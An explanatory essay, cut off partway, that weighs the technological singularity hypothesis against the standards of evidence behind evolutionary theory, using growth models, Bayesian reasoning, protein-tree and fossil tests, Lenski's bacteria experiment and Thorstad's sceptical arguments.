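# Is the technological singularity supported by scientific evidence? A comparison with established theories such as evolution

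## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence (AI), would accelerate uncontrollably and break with all earlier human history. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s. Critics call it a fringe idea with weak empirical support, unlike established theories such as evolution. Whether they are right depends partly on which claim they mean, because the word "singularity" has been used for several. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, including faster technological change, the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, and a crisis caused by growing complexity.

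### A quantity, an acceleration and a break

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad divides the claim into three parts: a quantity, the prediction that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and the prediction that this acceleration will cause a radical break in human history. He follows Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, whose *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012) introduced a volume of essays on the subject.

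The quantity is usually machine intelligence, but Eden (2016) lists others in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers: computations per second per dollar, rates of economic growth, total output of goods and services, and the flow of energy through a given mass. Anyone can check a claim about computing power per dollar against price records, but claims about intelligence are harder to check because researchers have no agreed scale for it. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) points out that exponential growth on one scale becomes a straight line on a logarithmic one. A prediction that machine intelligence will double every year therefore has no definite meaning until its author defines a doubling.

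Writers also differ on the size of the break. According to Thorstad, most advocates mean machines several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average person. The philosopher David Chalmers describes a machine that exceeds the cleverest human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Some people accept only part of the hypothesis. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both the acceleration and the coming of superintelligence (intellect far above any human's) but sees no reason to rank that step above earlier ones in the history of the cosmos.

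### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" in this sense goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam mentioned the idea in one sentence of a long obituary and gave no mechanism, date or measure.

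The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

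The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its present name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge described a point where "our models must be discarded" because greater-than-human minds drive progress. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully already felt an opaque wall across the future. Vinge thought that von Neumann had meant only ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Vinge also wrote that it would be surprising if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

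The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near*. In its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil argues from long-running trends in technology, which he extends to a singularity around 2045.

These writers do not all predict the same thing. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the discussion into three schools, and Sandberg found the same three main groups in the literature:

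- Accelerating change: technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up, typically along smooth curves. Kurzweil is the best-known advocate.
- The event horizon: past a certain point, people can no longer foresee what will happen. Vinge put this version at the centre.
- The intelligence explosion: AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating pace, as Good proposed.

An author may hold more than one version, as Vinge did, but the versions are logically separate and can be hard to reconcile. If technological change follows smooth curves that forecasters can extend for decades, the future is in that respect predictable, which conflicts with the idea of an event horizon. The versions also require different evidence. Historians and economists can test accelerating change against past records. An intelligence explosion is a claim about cause and effect, and the natural test is whether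 AI speeds up AI research, and by more with each generation. The event horizon is the hardest of the three to test because it is more about the limits of forecasters than about growth.

Superhuman AI alone would not show that growth is accelerating. Sandberg describes a simple model in which machine intelligence rises at a constant pace from a very low level. People notice little for a long time, then machines cross the fairly narrow human range, and the change looks sudden although progress has not accelerated. In 2016, Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but still thought runaway growth improbable.

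### What counts as accelerating growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time stays fixed, whereas linear growth adds the same amount each time. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten notes that a bank account earning 1% a year doubles in about 70 years and an economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23. Exponential growth is common in nature and society, and it need not be explosive. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes about 20.

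Exponential growth is "accelerating" in absolute terms, since each year's increase is larger than the last, but its percentage rate stays constant. Much confusion about the singularity comes from this ambiguity. A forecaster who extends an exponential trend assumes that growth will continue at the same percentage rate, whereas a prediction based on acceleration requires that rate to rise.

Growth with a rising percentage rate is super-exponential. Kurzweil's "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially, is one kind. Hyperbolic growth is a more extreme kind, in which the doubling times shrink so fast that the total would reach infinity at a finite date. A short equation covers many of the cases:

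dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of the quantity, dA/dt is its speed of growth, k is a positive constant, and r, the growth exponent, measures how strongly growth depends on the present level. Growth is linear when r is 0, faster than linear but slower than exponential when r is between 0 and 1, exponential when r is 1, and hyperbolic when r is above 1. Walsh illustrates hyperbolic growth with the function 1/(1 − t), for which r is 2. Its value is 1 at time 0, 2 at time 0.5, 4 at time 0.75 and 1,000 at time 0.999. At time 1 it has no finite value, while the exponential function 2^t equals 2.

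The table compares quantities that all start at 1 and all take two years to double for the first time.

| Type of growth | Rule | Time to a thousandfold rise | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The same amount every year | About 2,000 years | No |
| Exponential | Every doubling takes two years | About 20 years | No |
| Super-exponential but not hyperbolic | The growth rate doubles every ten years | About 13 years | No |
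| Hyperbolic, r about 1.15 | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | About 13 years | Yes, after 20 years |
| Hyperbolic, r = 2 | Each doubling takes half as long as the one before | Just under 4 years | Yes, after 4 years |

The two quantities that take 13 years to rise a thousandfold stay close together throughout that rise, but only one of them becomes infinite at a finite date. Someone who had measured either one over those years, with ordinary errors, could hardly tell which it was. A good fit between a hyperbolic curve and past data is therefore weak evidence of a singularity at the date where the curve goes to infinity.

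Thorstad writes that hyperbolic growth is the most common model of an intelligence explosion, and takes an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the example, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months, so nearly all of the growth comes near the end.

A growth curve can also flatten. In logistic growth, or an S-curve, a quantity grows exponentially at first and slows as it nears a ceiling. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and grow at the same initial pace, but one keeps doubling every two years and the other has a ceiling of 1,000. After ten years, the unlimited quantity is 32 and the limited one is 31. After 20 years they are 1,024 and 506, and after 30 years they are 32,768 and 970. The two are hard to tell apart from early data, so a supporter of the singularity hypothesis has to show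 that growth is rapid and that it will stay rapid.

Almost nobody expects progress to become literally infinite. Sandberg includes infinite progress among the nine meanings but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. Felten knows of no theoretical basis for it. Kurzweil writes in *The Six Epochs* that growth rates will remain finite, however extreme. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he compares the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, past which an outsider can hardly see, rather than to a point of infinite density. A growth equation that reaches infinity must stop applying at some point, but it may still describe growth accurately before then, which is why Sandberg objects to critics who dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. The claim worth testing is that growth will accelerate long enough to transform human life before some limit stops it.

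### Theory, hypothesis, trend and forecast

A scientific theory, such as evolution, is a well-tested explanation that ties together a large body of facts and yields predictions about new ones, not a guess, as the word means in everyday speech. A hypothesis is a proposed answer that still has to pass such tests. An observed trend is a pattern in measurements, which may hold for decades without being fully explained. Walsh gives the example of Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years since 1975. A forecast is a statement about the future, ideally with a date and a probability.

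Writers on the singularity move freely between trends, hypotheses and forecasts. Moore's law is a trend, Good's account of machines that design better machines is a hypothesis about a mechanism, and Kurzweil's 2045 is a forecast. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. Fifty years of faster chips do not confirm a forecast for 2045. The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine that Good had thought likely by then, which counted against his date more than against his mechanism.

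A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. "A singularity will come one day" is not falsifiable, because its supporters can always ask for more time. Vinge's version is easier to test, because he gave dates and described what people should expect to see if no singularity were on its way: hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate ever more complex design work, and very powerful machines would exist without any intellectual runaway. Kurzweil makes both testable and untestable claims. Anyone can check price trends in computing, but Kurzweil also predicts that intelligence will eventually fill the universe. In *Appendix L*, an essay on Kurzweil, the historian Michael Bess calls that vision neither verifiable nor falsifiable, since nobody can stand outside history to check it.

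Falsifiability gives a yes-or-no answer, but most evidence supports or weakens a claim only to some degree. The likelihood ratio measures that degree. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. Multiplying the prior odds of a hypothesis by this ratio gives the updated odds. For example, if the odds start at 1 to 99, a probability of 1%, and an observation is ten times more probable under the hypothesis than under its rival, the odds become 10 to 99, or about 9%. An observation that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. The first ten years of the S-curve above are close to that case, because a rise from 1 to about 31 hardly favours endless growth over growth that will soon flatten.

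The starting odds matter too. Thorstad regards the singularity hypothesis as improbable at the outset because the sustained growth it requires is so unusual, and he concludes that it needs strong evidence to match. But if the starting odds were zero, no evidence could change them. Good, a Bayesian statistician, used this method of updating. According to Gizmodo, he did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability so that new data could still make a difference.

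Two questions follow. How well does the evidence available now support the singularity hypothesis, and what evidence would support it better?

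## How evolution earned its standing as an established theory

Evolutionary theory makes two main claims, and biologists support them with different kinds of evidence. Common descent is the claim that living species branched from shared ancestors, as in a family tree. Natural selection is the main explanation of how species become adapted to their surroundings. Individuals differ, parents pass some of those differences on, and the variants that leave more offspring become more common. In the 1970s, the philosopher Karl Popper, who made falsifiability famous as the mark of a scientific theory, accepted common descent but doubted that scientists could test natural selection.

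### Popper's doubt and retraction

In his 1974 intellectual autobiography, Popper concluded that Darwinism was "not a testable scientific theory, but a metaphysical research programme". He meant "metaphysical research programme" partly as praise, since such a programme shows scientists which problems matter and what a good solution would look like. Creationists quoted the sentence as an admission that evolution is not science. Sonleitner (1986), in *What Did Karl Popper Really Say About Evolution?*, shows that they misread it, because Popper was writing about natural selection and regarded common descent as well tested.

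*Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?* (Dolbeault, 2024) sets out Popper's reasons for doubting that natural selection could be tested. Biologists can often tell which organisms are well adapted only by seeing which ones survive. If "well adapted" simply means "survives", the statement that the best adapted survive is true by definition, and no observation can count against it. Popper also thought natural selection ruled out too little. If explorers found just three species of bacteria on Mars, a Darwinian could say that only these three had been well enough adapted to survive, and could give the same explanation if they found one species or none. Natural selection does predict gradual change, but so do several rival theories.

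In 1978, Popper withdrew his charge that natural selection was untestable. Critical Rationalism's *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin's theory of evolution* (2010) reprints the passage, in which he also wrote that severe tests of the theory were hard to find. As an example of selection that people could watch happening, he gave industrial melanism, the spread of dark moths in sooty districts.

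Some philosophers think the retraction changed little. According to Dolbeault, Popper now held that a strict version of the theory, in which selection for survival explains everything, was testable but false, because some traits spread by attracting mates. He still thought the broader version, which includes sexual selection, was hard to test. In *Popper's Shifting Appraisal of Evolutionary Theory*, Elgin and Sober (2017) also argue that he kept the substance of his first view. His complaint has some force against natural selection stated in general terms, but much less against a specific hypothesis about a specific population, because testing can show such a hypothesis to be false.

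Common descent raises a different difficulty, since nobody can rerun the history of life. In a letter to *New Scientist* in 1980, Popper affirmed that palaeontology and other historical sciences are scientific and that researchers can often test their hypotheses. Sonleitner explains that a hypothesis about a unique past event has consequences for what exists today. If mammals evolved from reptiles, there should be fossils of intermediate animals, and the DNA of living reptiles and mammals should fit the same history. Scientists can test such a hypothesis without repeating the event, as long as they can repeat the observations.

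### Five proteins and one family tree

Popper's remark prompted the New Zealand biologist David Penny to look for a prediction of evolutionary theory that could fail. He chose one about common descent, which Popper had not doubted. In 1982 Penny, Les Foulds and Michael Hendy compared the sequences of five proteins in 11 species. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its sequence differs between species because mutations accumulate over time. For each protein separately, the researchers looked for the family trees that needed the fewest mutations to produce the observed sequences.

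The five proteins gave nearly the same tree, although 11 species can form more than 34 million different trees. Three species can form only one tree if its root is not marked. That tree has three branches, and a fourth species can join any of them, which makes three possible trees. Each of these has five branches, so a fifth species raises the number to 15. For 11 species the number is 3 × 5 × 7 × 9 × 11 × 13 × 15 × 17, or 34,459,425, which matches a table of tree counts from the University of Connecticut.

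Common descent explains the agreement. When one species splits into two, all of its genes go through the same split. A mutation that later arises on one branch passes only to the species that descend from that branch. The five proteins collect different mutations along the same branches, so each preserves a record of the same splits. Biologists also expect small disagreements, because the same mutation can occur twice and a later mutation can erase an earlier one.

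If the 11 species had separate origins and their proteins differed at random, the tree from one protein would not help predict the tree from the next. If all trees were equally likely, the chance that a second protein would give exactly the same tree would be one in 34 million. A tree of 11 species has 16 close neighbours, which differ from it by one swap of adjacent branches, so the chance of getting either the same tree or a close neighbour is still only about one in two million.

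However, chance is a weak alternative to common descent. Two species might instead have similar proteins because they live in similar ways and need their proteins to do similar work. This explanation fits the result less well than common descent does, because similar needs would have to produce the same grouping of species for proteins with different functions. *Statistical evidence for common ancestry* (Baum et al., 2016) later tested this explanation more directly by allowing for ecological traits that might produce similarity. The paper also checked whether fossil primates had fewer newly evolved differences than living ones, as common descent implies. The tests overwhelmingly rejected separate ancestry, both for primate species and for primate families.

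### A statistical test of one ancestor for all life

Most biologists accept the much bolder claim that all known life shares a single ancestor. They have usually supported it by pointing to features that all cells share, above all a nearly universal genetic code. In an essay for the National Center for Science Education, Baum asks why biologists had published so few statistical tests of common ancestry of any kind.

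The biochemist Douglas Theobald published a test in 2010 of whether all present-day life shares a single ancestor. He used 23 proteins from 12 species, according to Science News' *All present-day life arose from a single ancestor* (2010). Four species were bacteria, four were archaea (single-celled organisms that form a separate domain of life) and four were eukaryotes, the domain that includes plants and animals. He compared models that put all the species on one evolutionary tree with models that divided them among two or more unconnected trees.

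If groups A and B have separate origins, their proteins are statistically independent, and the probabilities multiply:

P(all the sequences, given separate ancestry) = P(sequences in A) × P(sequences in B)

If the groups share an ancestor, the proteins in one group help to predict those in another, and their combined probability can be higher than the product of the groups' separate probabilities. Theobald also penalized models for extra adjustable parameters, since a more complicated model can always fit the data more closely. The single-ancestor model beat its best rival by a factor of at least 10^2,860, and by 10^3,489 when he let species swap genes, as microbes often do. The result did not show that life began only once, because other early forms may have died out.

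Critics soon questioned the test, though they accepted its conclusion. In *The common ancestry of life*, Koonin and Wolf (2010) argued that the test had only measured how similar the proteins were. They made artificial proteins by drawing amino acids at random, position by position, from the frequencies found in real ones. These sequences resembled one another but had no common ancestor. Koonin and Wolf made 100 sets of 20 sequences, split each set in half, and tested whether one tree or two fitted better. One tree fitted better every time, by an average factor of about 10^220.

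Yonezawa and Hasegawa (2012), in *Some Problems in Proving the Existence of the Universal Common Ancestor*, raised two further problems with Theobald's test. First, researchers align sequences before comparing them, inserting gaps so that matching stretches line up, and this makes even unrelated sequences look more alike. Second, Theobald's models did not allow for convergence, in which unrelated proteins become similar. Yonezawa and Hasegawa ran the test on two apparently unrelated genes from cows, deer and hippopotamuses. The best-fitting model favoured a common origin when they used the DNA sequences, but separate origins when they used the amino acid sequences.

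Theobald (2011), in *On universal common ancestry, sequence similarity, and phylogenetic structure*, replied that a family tree produces groups within groups as well as similarity. For example, A and B share changes that C lacks, while A, B and C share others that D lacks. He constructed four artificial sequences that were very similar but grouped in contradictory ways, and the test correctly favoured separate ancestry. He also scored four kinds of model on both the real proteins and Koonin and Wolf's artificial ones. The table shows how far each model scored behind the best one, in natural logarithms.

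| Model | What it can account for | Real proteins | Artificial proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ancestry, one branching tree | Similarity and nested groups | Best | 125 behind |
| Separate ancestry, best version | Nested groups within each tree, but not similarity between trees | 6,889 behind | 643 behind |
| Star tree, in which all lineages split at once | Similarity only | 22,170 behind | 292 behind |
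| Random draws, position by position | Similarity only | 24,432 behind | Best |

A gap of 6,889 corresponds to a factor of almost 10^3,000. On the real proteins, the models that can explain only similarity did worst, so similarity alone cannot account for Theobald's result. He also scrambled and realigned the sequences, and estimated that bias from alignment made up at most about 10% of the scores.

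De Oliveira Martins and Posada (2016) continued the dispute in *Infinitely long branches and an informal test of common ancestry*. They simulated sets of eight unrelated sequences, and the test wrongly favoured common ancestry in more than 97% of them. They concluded that nobody should trust the test unless other evidence has already ruled out convergence.

Koonin and Wolf provide some of that other evidence. For about 10% of known enzyme functions, biologists have found proteins that do the same job without any detectable similarity. Proteins therefore don't need similar sequences to perform the same function, and Koonin and Wolf consider convergence in more than 100 universal proteins virtually impossible. Theobald's reply answers the objection that he measured only similarity, but the enormous factor by which he favoured common ancestry applies only to the rivals he modelled. He said that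 his result was not absolute proof and invited others to test new models against his.

### A fossil fish in rocks of a chosen age

Fossils offer another test of common descent because they show when animals lived. If four-legged land animals descend from fish, some creatures must have combined the features of both. By the late 1990s, palaeontologists knew of suitable fish from about 385 million years ago and four-limbed animals from about 365 million years ago. A team led by Neil Shubin and Ted Daeschler decided to search for fossils from the period in between.

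Shubin told the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, that the idea for the dig came from an undergraduate geology textbook. The team wanted exposed rocks of the right age and type and chose Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic. Macmillan's textbook chapter *How does the fossil record reveal information about evolutionary changes?* says the researchers searched one ancient streambed for three summers and found little of interest. In 2004 they saw a snout sticking out of the rock. Science News' *Amphibious Ancestors* reports that within two weeks they had three specimens from floodplain sediments about 382 million years old.

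They named the animal *Tiktaalik*. It had scales and fins like a fish, but also a flat head, a neck, and bones inside its fins that match those of an upper arm, forearm and wrist. Palaeontologists had expected such an animal, so Zimmer (2006), in *Walking Towards Land*, observed that the discovery was in some ways not news, and that this made it just as important.

A failed search would have weakened the case for common descent only slightly, because fossils are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the team had a 10% chance of finding such a fossil if common descent is true and a 0.1% chance if it is false. Finding one would multiply the odds in favour of common descent by 100, while not finding one would multiply them by about 0.9. A successful prediction can therefore be strong evidence for a theory even when a failed one would have been only weak evidence against it.

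Four years after the announcement of *Tiktaalik*, Grzegorz Niedźwiedzki and colleagues described fossil trackways from a quarry in Poland. They attributed the tracks to four-limbed animals and dated them to about 395 million years ago, more than ten million years before *Tiktaalik*. Other researchers have suggested that fish made the marks. If the original interpretation is right, *Tiktaalik* lived too late to be the ancestor of the first four-limbed animals. It would be a late survivor of the group they came from, and its discoverers would have found it in rocks that formed after the main transition.

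The tracks therefore weaken the claim that *Tiktaalik* appeared at exactly the predicted time. But its combination of fish and land-animal features is still much easier to explain with common descent than without it. The tracks also move the origin of four-limbed animals back only modestly on a timescale of hundreds of millions of years. A mammal in the same Polish rocks would be a far more serious problem, since it would have lived long before any of its supposed ancestors.

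### Bacteria that evolve under observation

Protein trees and fossils support common descent but do not show natural selection at work. Biologists can watch selection happen in organisms that reproduce quickly. *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. In February 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one genotype, in identical flasks with a limited supply of the sugar glucose. Every day his laboratory moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask. The bacteria then multiply about a hundredfold, over between six and seven generations, before the next transfer. The laboratory freezes a sample every 75 days, or about 500 generations.

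The frozen bacteria can be revived, and this helps with Popper's worry about circular reasoning. Researchers can grow later bacteria together with their own ancestors and measure which multiply faster. If selection has adapted the bacteria to the flasks, the descendants should multiply faster, but if only random drift has changed them, they should have no general advantage. Researchers have found that the descendants do multiply faster. According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a biologist might once have predicted that the populations would reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand generations, yet they were still adapting after 61,500.

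The most striking change involved citrate, a second possible food. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* traces the citrate in the flasks to a 1950 recipe that later laboratories kept using out of habit. The flasks contained about 12 times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose, but the original bacteria could not feed on citrate when oxygen was present. After about 15 years, one of the 12 populations evolved the ability to do so.

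The ability to use citrate might have needed a single very rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that made it more likely. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski revived frozen bacteria from many different generations and let them evolve again. If only one rare mutation was needed, samples of every age should have had the same small chance of producing citrate users. Later samples produced them more often, which supported the second explanation.

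The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had imagined this kind of test on a larger scale. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* recounts his thought experiment of rewinding the tape of life and playing it again, which he expected to produce a radically different outcome. Lenski's laboratory has replayed other episodes too. For more than 10,000 generations, the citrate users lived beside bacteria that could not use citrate, until the latter died out. In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) went back to the frozen samples to investigate why.

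Not everyone accepts that history mattered so much. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, point out that no other population has evolved citrate use in the 20 years since. In earlier work, their laboratory selected for citrate use more directly and obtained it within about 100 generations, so the long wait may be due in large part to how Lenski set up his flasks. Both sides agree that mutation and selection produced the ability. The experiment is small compared with the history of life. It shows that selection can adapt a population and occasionally give it a new ability, but it cannot show by itself that fish gave rise to land animals.

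### Why independent lines of evidence count for more

A hundred observations of one kind may all share one mistake. Suppose a method has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it support a hypothesis whether or not the hypothesis is true, and that without the flaw it always gives the right answer. A positive result is then ten times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. A hundred more positive results from the same method leave that likelihood ratio at 10, because the flaw would have produced all of them. Positive results from three such methods with unrelated flaws raise it to 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000.

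The same reasoning limits Theobald's factor of 10^2,860. If there were even one chance in a thousand that some process he left out would give unrelated organisms proteins with this pattern, the true likelihood ratio could not exceed about 1,000. Adding more proteins of the same kind would not help much. Evidence unaffected by that unknown process would help far more.

Biologists have plenty of independent evidence for common ancestry. Theobald lists the geographical distribution of species, fossils, comparative anatomy, the development of embryos and molecular biology, though most of this evidence concerns ancestry within large groups such as animals or plants. An error in dating rocks could mislead palaeontologists about *Tiktaalik*, the animal with a neck and fins found in Arctic rock, and mistaken assumptions about how proteins change could distort the tree drawn from Penny's five proteins,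 but neither error would explain both findings. Some evidence is only partly independent, however. The five proteins collected mutations separately, but the researchers analysed them all by the same method.

### The features of a well-supported theory

These cases suggest five features that can serve as a standard for other claims:

- A mechanism that people have observed at work. Lenski's laboratory has watched mutation and selection adapt bacteria for decades, although in much simpler conditions than those in nature.
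- Risky predictions that came true. A prediction is risky if it would probably fail were the theory false. The agreement among Penny's five proteins is a better example than *Tiktaalik*, because a disagreement would also have hurt the theory.
- Independent lines of evidence that agree, such as fossils and protein sequences.
- Rivals that researchers have tested and beaten. Pure chance is often the easiest rival to defeat, and the argument over Theobald's test shows that critics are right to ask for better ones.
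- Known conditions of failure. Strongly contradictory protein trees would count against common descent, as would mammals in rocks that formed long before the first land animals.

A theory can have these features to different degrees, and so can its parts. The case for natural selection as a process is very strong, but Popper had reason to say that its account of any particular trait may be hard to test. Agreement among scientists, which is nearly complete for evolution, is not on the list because it should result from good evidence and adds nothing to that evidence.

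### How fair the comparison is

Evolutionary theory mainly explains the past and predicts what researchers will find in rocks, sequences and living populations. It does not date unique future events and, as Dolbeault notes, cannot predict that a particular new species will form in a given place at a given time. Biologists do try to make short-term forecasts. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* mentions projections of which species will survive climate change and how disease-causing microbes will vary. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* goes further, arguing that evolution is predictable because unrelated lineages have evolved the same solution in many cases. But even this argument is about which kinds of organisms are likely to evolve, and it gives no dates.

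The singularity hypothesis is about a unique future event, and many of its supporters give dates for it. It would be unfair to demand the kind of evidence that supports common descent, because past events leave traces that anyone can re-examine, while future events have left none yet. Requiring such traces would mean rejecting every forecast, including reliable ones such as those of eclipses.

The theories' difference in age also makes the comparison uneven. Koonin and Wolf write that universal common ancestry remained an untested and hardly testable speculation for a century after Darwin proposed it, until molecular biology made it possible to test. A hypothesis can therefore lack strong support for a long time and still be true. However, Darwin already had a great deal of evidence for more limited claims in 1859. Theobald notes that he committed himself only to the view that animals descend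 from at most four or five ancestors, and plants from an equal or smaller number.

The comparison with evolution is fairest when critics apply it to what a forecast assumes about the present. Researchers can already check whether AI speeds up AI research, much as Lenski looked for selection in his flasks. Supporters of the singularity can make short-range predictions that would probably fail if their hypothesis were wrong, and say in advance which results would change their minds. They can also compare their hypothesis with serious rivals, such as steady exponential growth or an S-curve, rather than with the assumption that nothing will change.

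Popper wrote that there was "no law of evolution", only the historical fact that plants and animals have changed, and he criticized philosophers who claimed that evolution followed inexorable laws. A forecast that technology must keep accelerating because it has accelerated so far resembles those supposed laws more than it resembles common descent. Supporting such a forecast requires a reason to expect that the causes of past growth will continue to operate.

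A well-understood mechanism would supply part of that reason, but it would not be enough to predict how far or how fast growth will go. Biologists understood how mutation and selection work long before Lenski's experiment began in 1988, but they could not use that knowledge to predict which of his 12 populations would evolve the ability to use citrate, in which year, or how long all 12 would keep adapting.

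## The case that the singularity lacks scientific support

The most thorough sceptical argument is Thorstad's. He grants his opponents a good deal: general intelligence may be a coherent idea, and machines may come close to the human level. He doubts only that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above our own. He does not call such growth impossible. His claim is that supporters carry the burden of proof and have not met it, and he gives five considerations:

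- Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures.
- A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process of self-improvement.
- Physical laws and scarce resources limit growth.
- Computers' performance at tasks that seem to need intelligence has grown far more slowly than their computing power.

Thorstad also finds Chalmers's and Bostrom's defences of the hypothesis too weak to overcome these doubts. In his view, supporters must do more than show that runaway growth is possible or that no evidence rules it out.

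### What a low starting probability demands

Thorstad uses "extraordinary" to mean improbable before anyone looks at the specific evidence. He gives no figure, so 0.1% serves here as an illustration. Raising that probability to 50% requires evidence that is 999 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. A finding that is 10 times as probable if the hypothesis is true raises it to about 1%, and three independent findings of that strength raise it to just over 50%.

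| Starting probability | Likelihood ratio needed for even odds | Probability after evidence with a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | About 9% |
| 1% | 99 | About 50% |
| 10% | 9 | About 92% |

The same evidence can leave a reader doubtful or nearly convinced, depending on the starting figure. That figure depends on the comparison class, the set of past cases used to judge how often such things happen. Thorstad uses cases of growth that looked explosive and then slowed. World population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a famous model from 1960 predicted it would reach infinity in 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off.

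A reader of *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, proposed a different class, based on some analyses suggesting that economic growth has been hyperbolic over the very long run. If those analyses are right, a forecast that the pattern will roughly continue hardly seems extraordinary. The reader conceded that the forecast is about the economy and does not by itself imply a singularity in intelligence.

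A third class is computing, where, by Thorstad's figures, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33-million-fold. This growth was roughly exponential and continued only because companies kept adding researchers. A very low starting probability is therefore easier to defend for sustained hyperbolic growth than for sustained exponential growth.

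The starting probability also depends on how much the hypothesis claims. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, defend a strong and a weak version, and argue that the weak one has better arguments and faces less serious objections. Thorstad dismissed the weak version in a podcast interview with Haimes, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* (2025). By his account, its supporters expect AI to improve until it reaches general intelligence, but no longer insist that growth will accelerate or that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He called this "an entirely different claim" and accused them of backing away from earlier writers' claims.

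Thorstad is right that evidence for the weak version does not automatically support the strong one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed there, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, but the basic shape of the growth curve would not change. That would be dramatic, but it would not be sustained acceleration. Similarly, a low starting probability for the strong version is no reason to dismiss the weak one, which asserts less and is therefore easier to satisfy. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a philosopher's assessment of the recent criticism, rates the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could significantly change AI's capabilities in a short time.

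People also disagree about how long the acceleration must last. Another reader of *Summary* asked why a few days of explosive growth would not be enough. A defender of Thorstad's position replied that brief acceleration produces something like the rise in population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. A single leap to superintelligence would avoid this problem, but it would abandon the repeated self-improvement on which the hypothesis has traditionally rested. The reader who had asked the question countered that the break comes when humans stop being the cleverest agents in the world, whatever the growth curve does afterwards. If so, acceleration matters much less, and the argument is about whether superhuman AI will arrive.

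### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad explains the second consideration by comparing research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The easy fish in the shallows are caught first, and the rest are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer. Economists have measured this decline in research productivity in several fields, including chip-making. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with AI would not stop the decline, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

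Walsh shows that diminishing gains could cap an AI system's intelligence even if it kept improving itself forever. If it started at an intelligence of 1 and gained 1/2 in the first round of self-improvement, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, it would never get past 2. But diminishing gains do not always create a ceiling. If the gains were 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total would eventually pass any number, though extremely slowly.

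Growth can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find, as long as the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. For example, each doubling of AI's abilities might take 1.5 times as much research as the last but also double the amount of research AI can do per month. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second would take 9 and the third less than 7. If each doubling took three times as much research as the last, the second would take 18 months and the third 27. Thorstad's second consideration is therefore a reason for doubt, but its strength depends on how fast research supply and difficulty are measured to grow, and he does not treat it as decisive.

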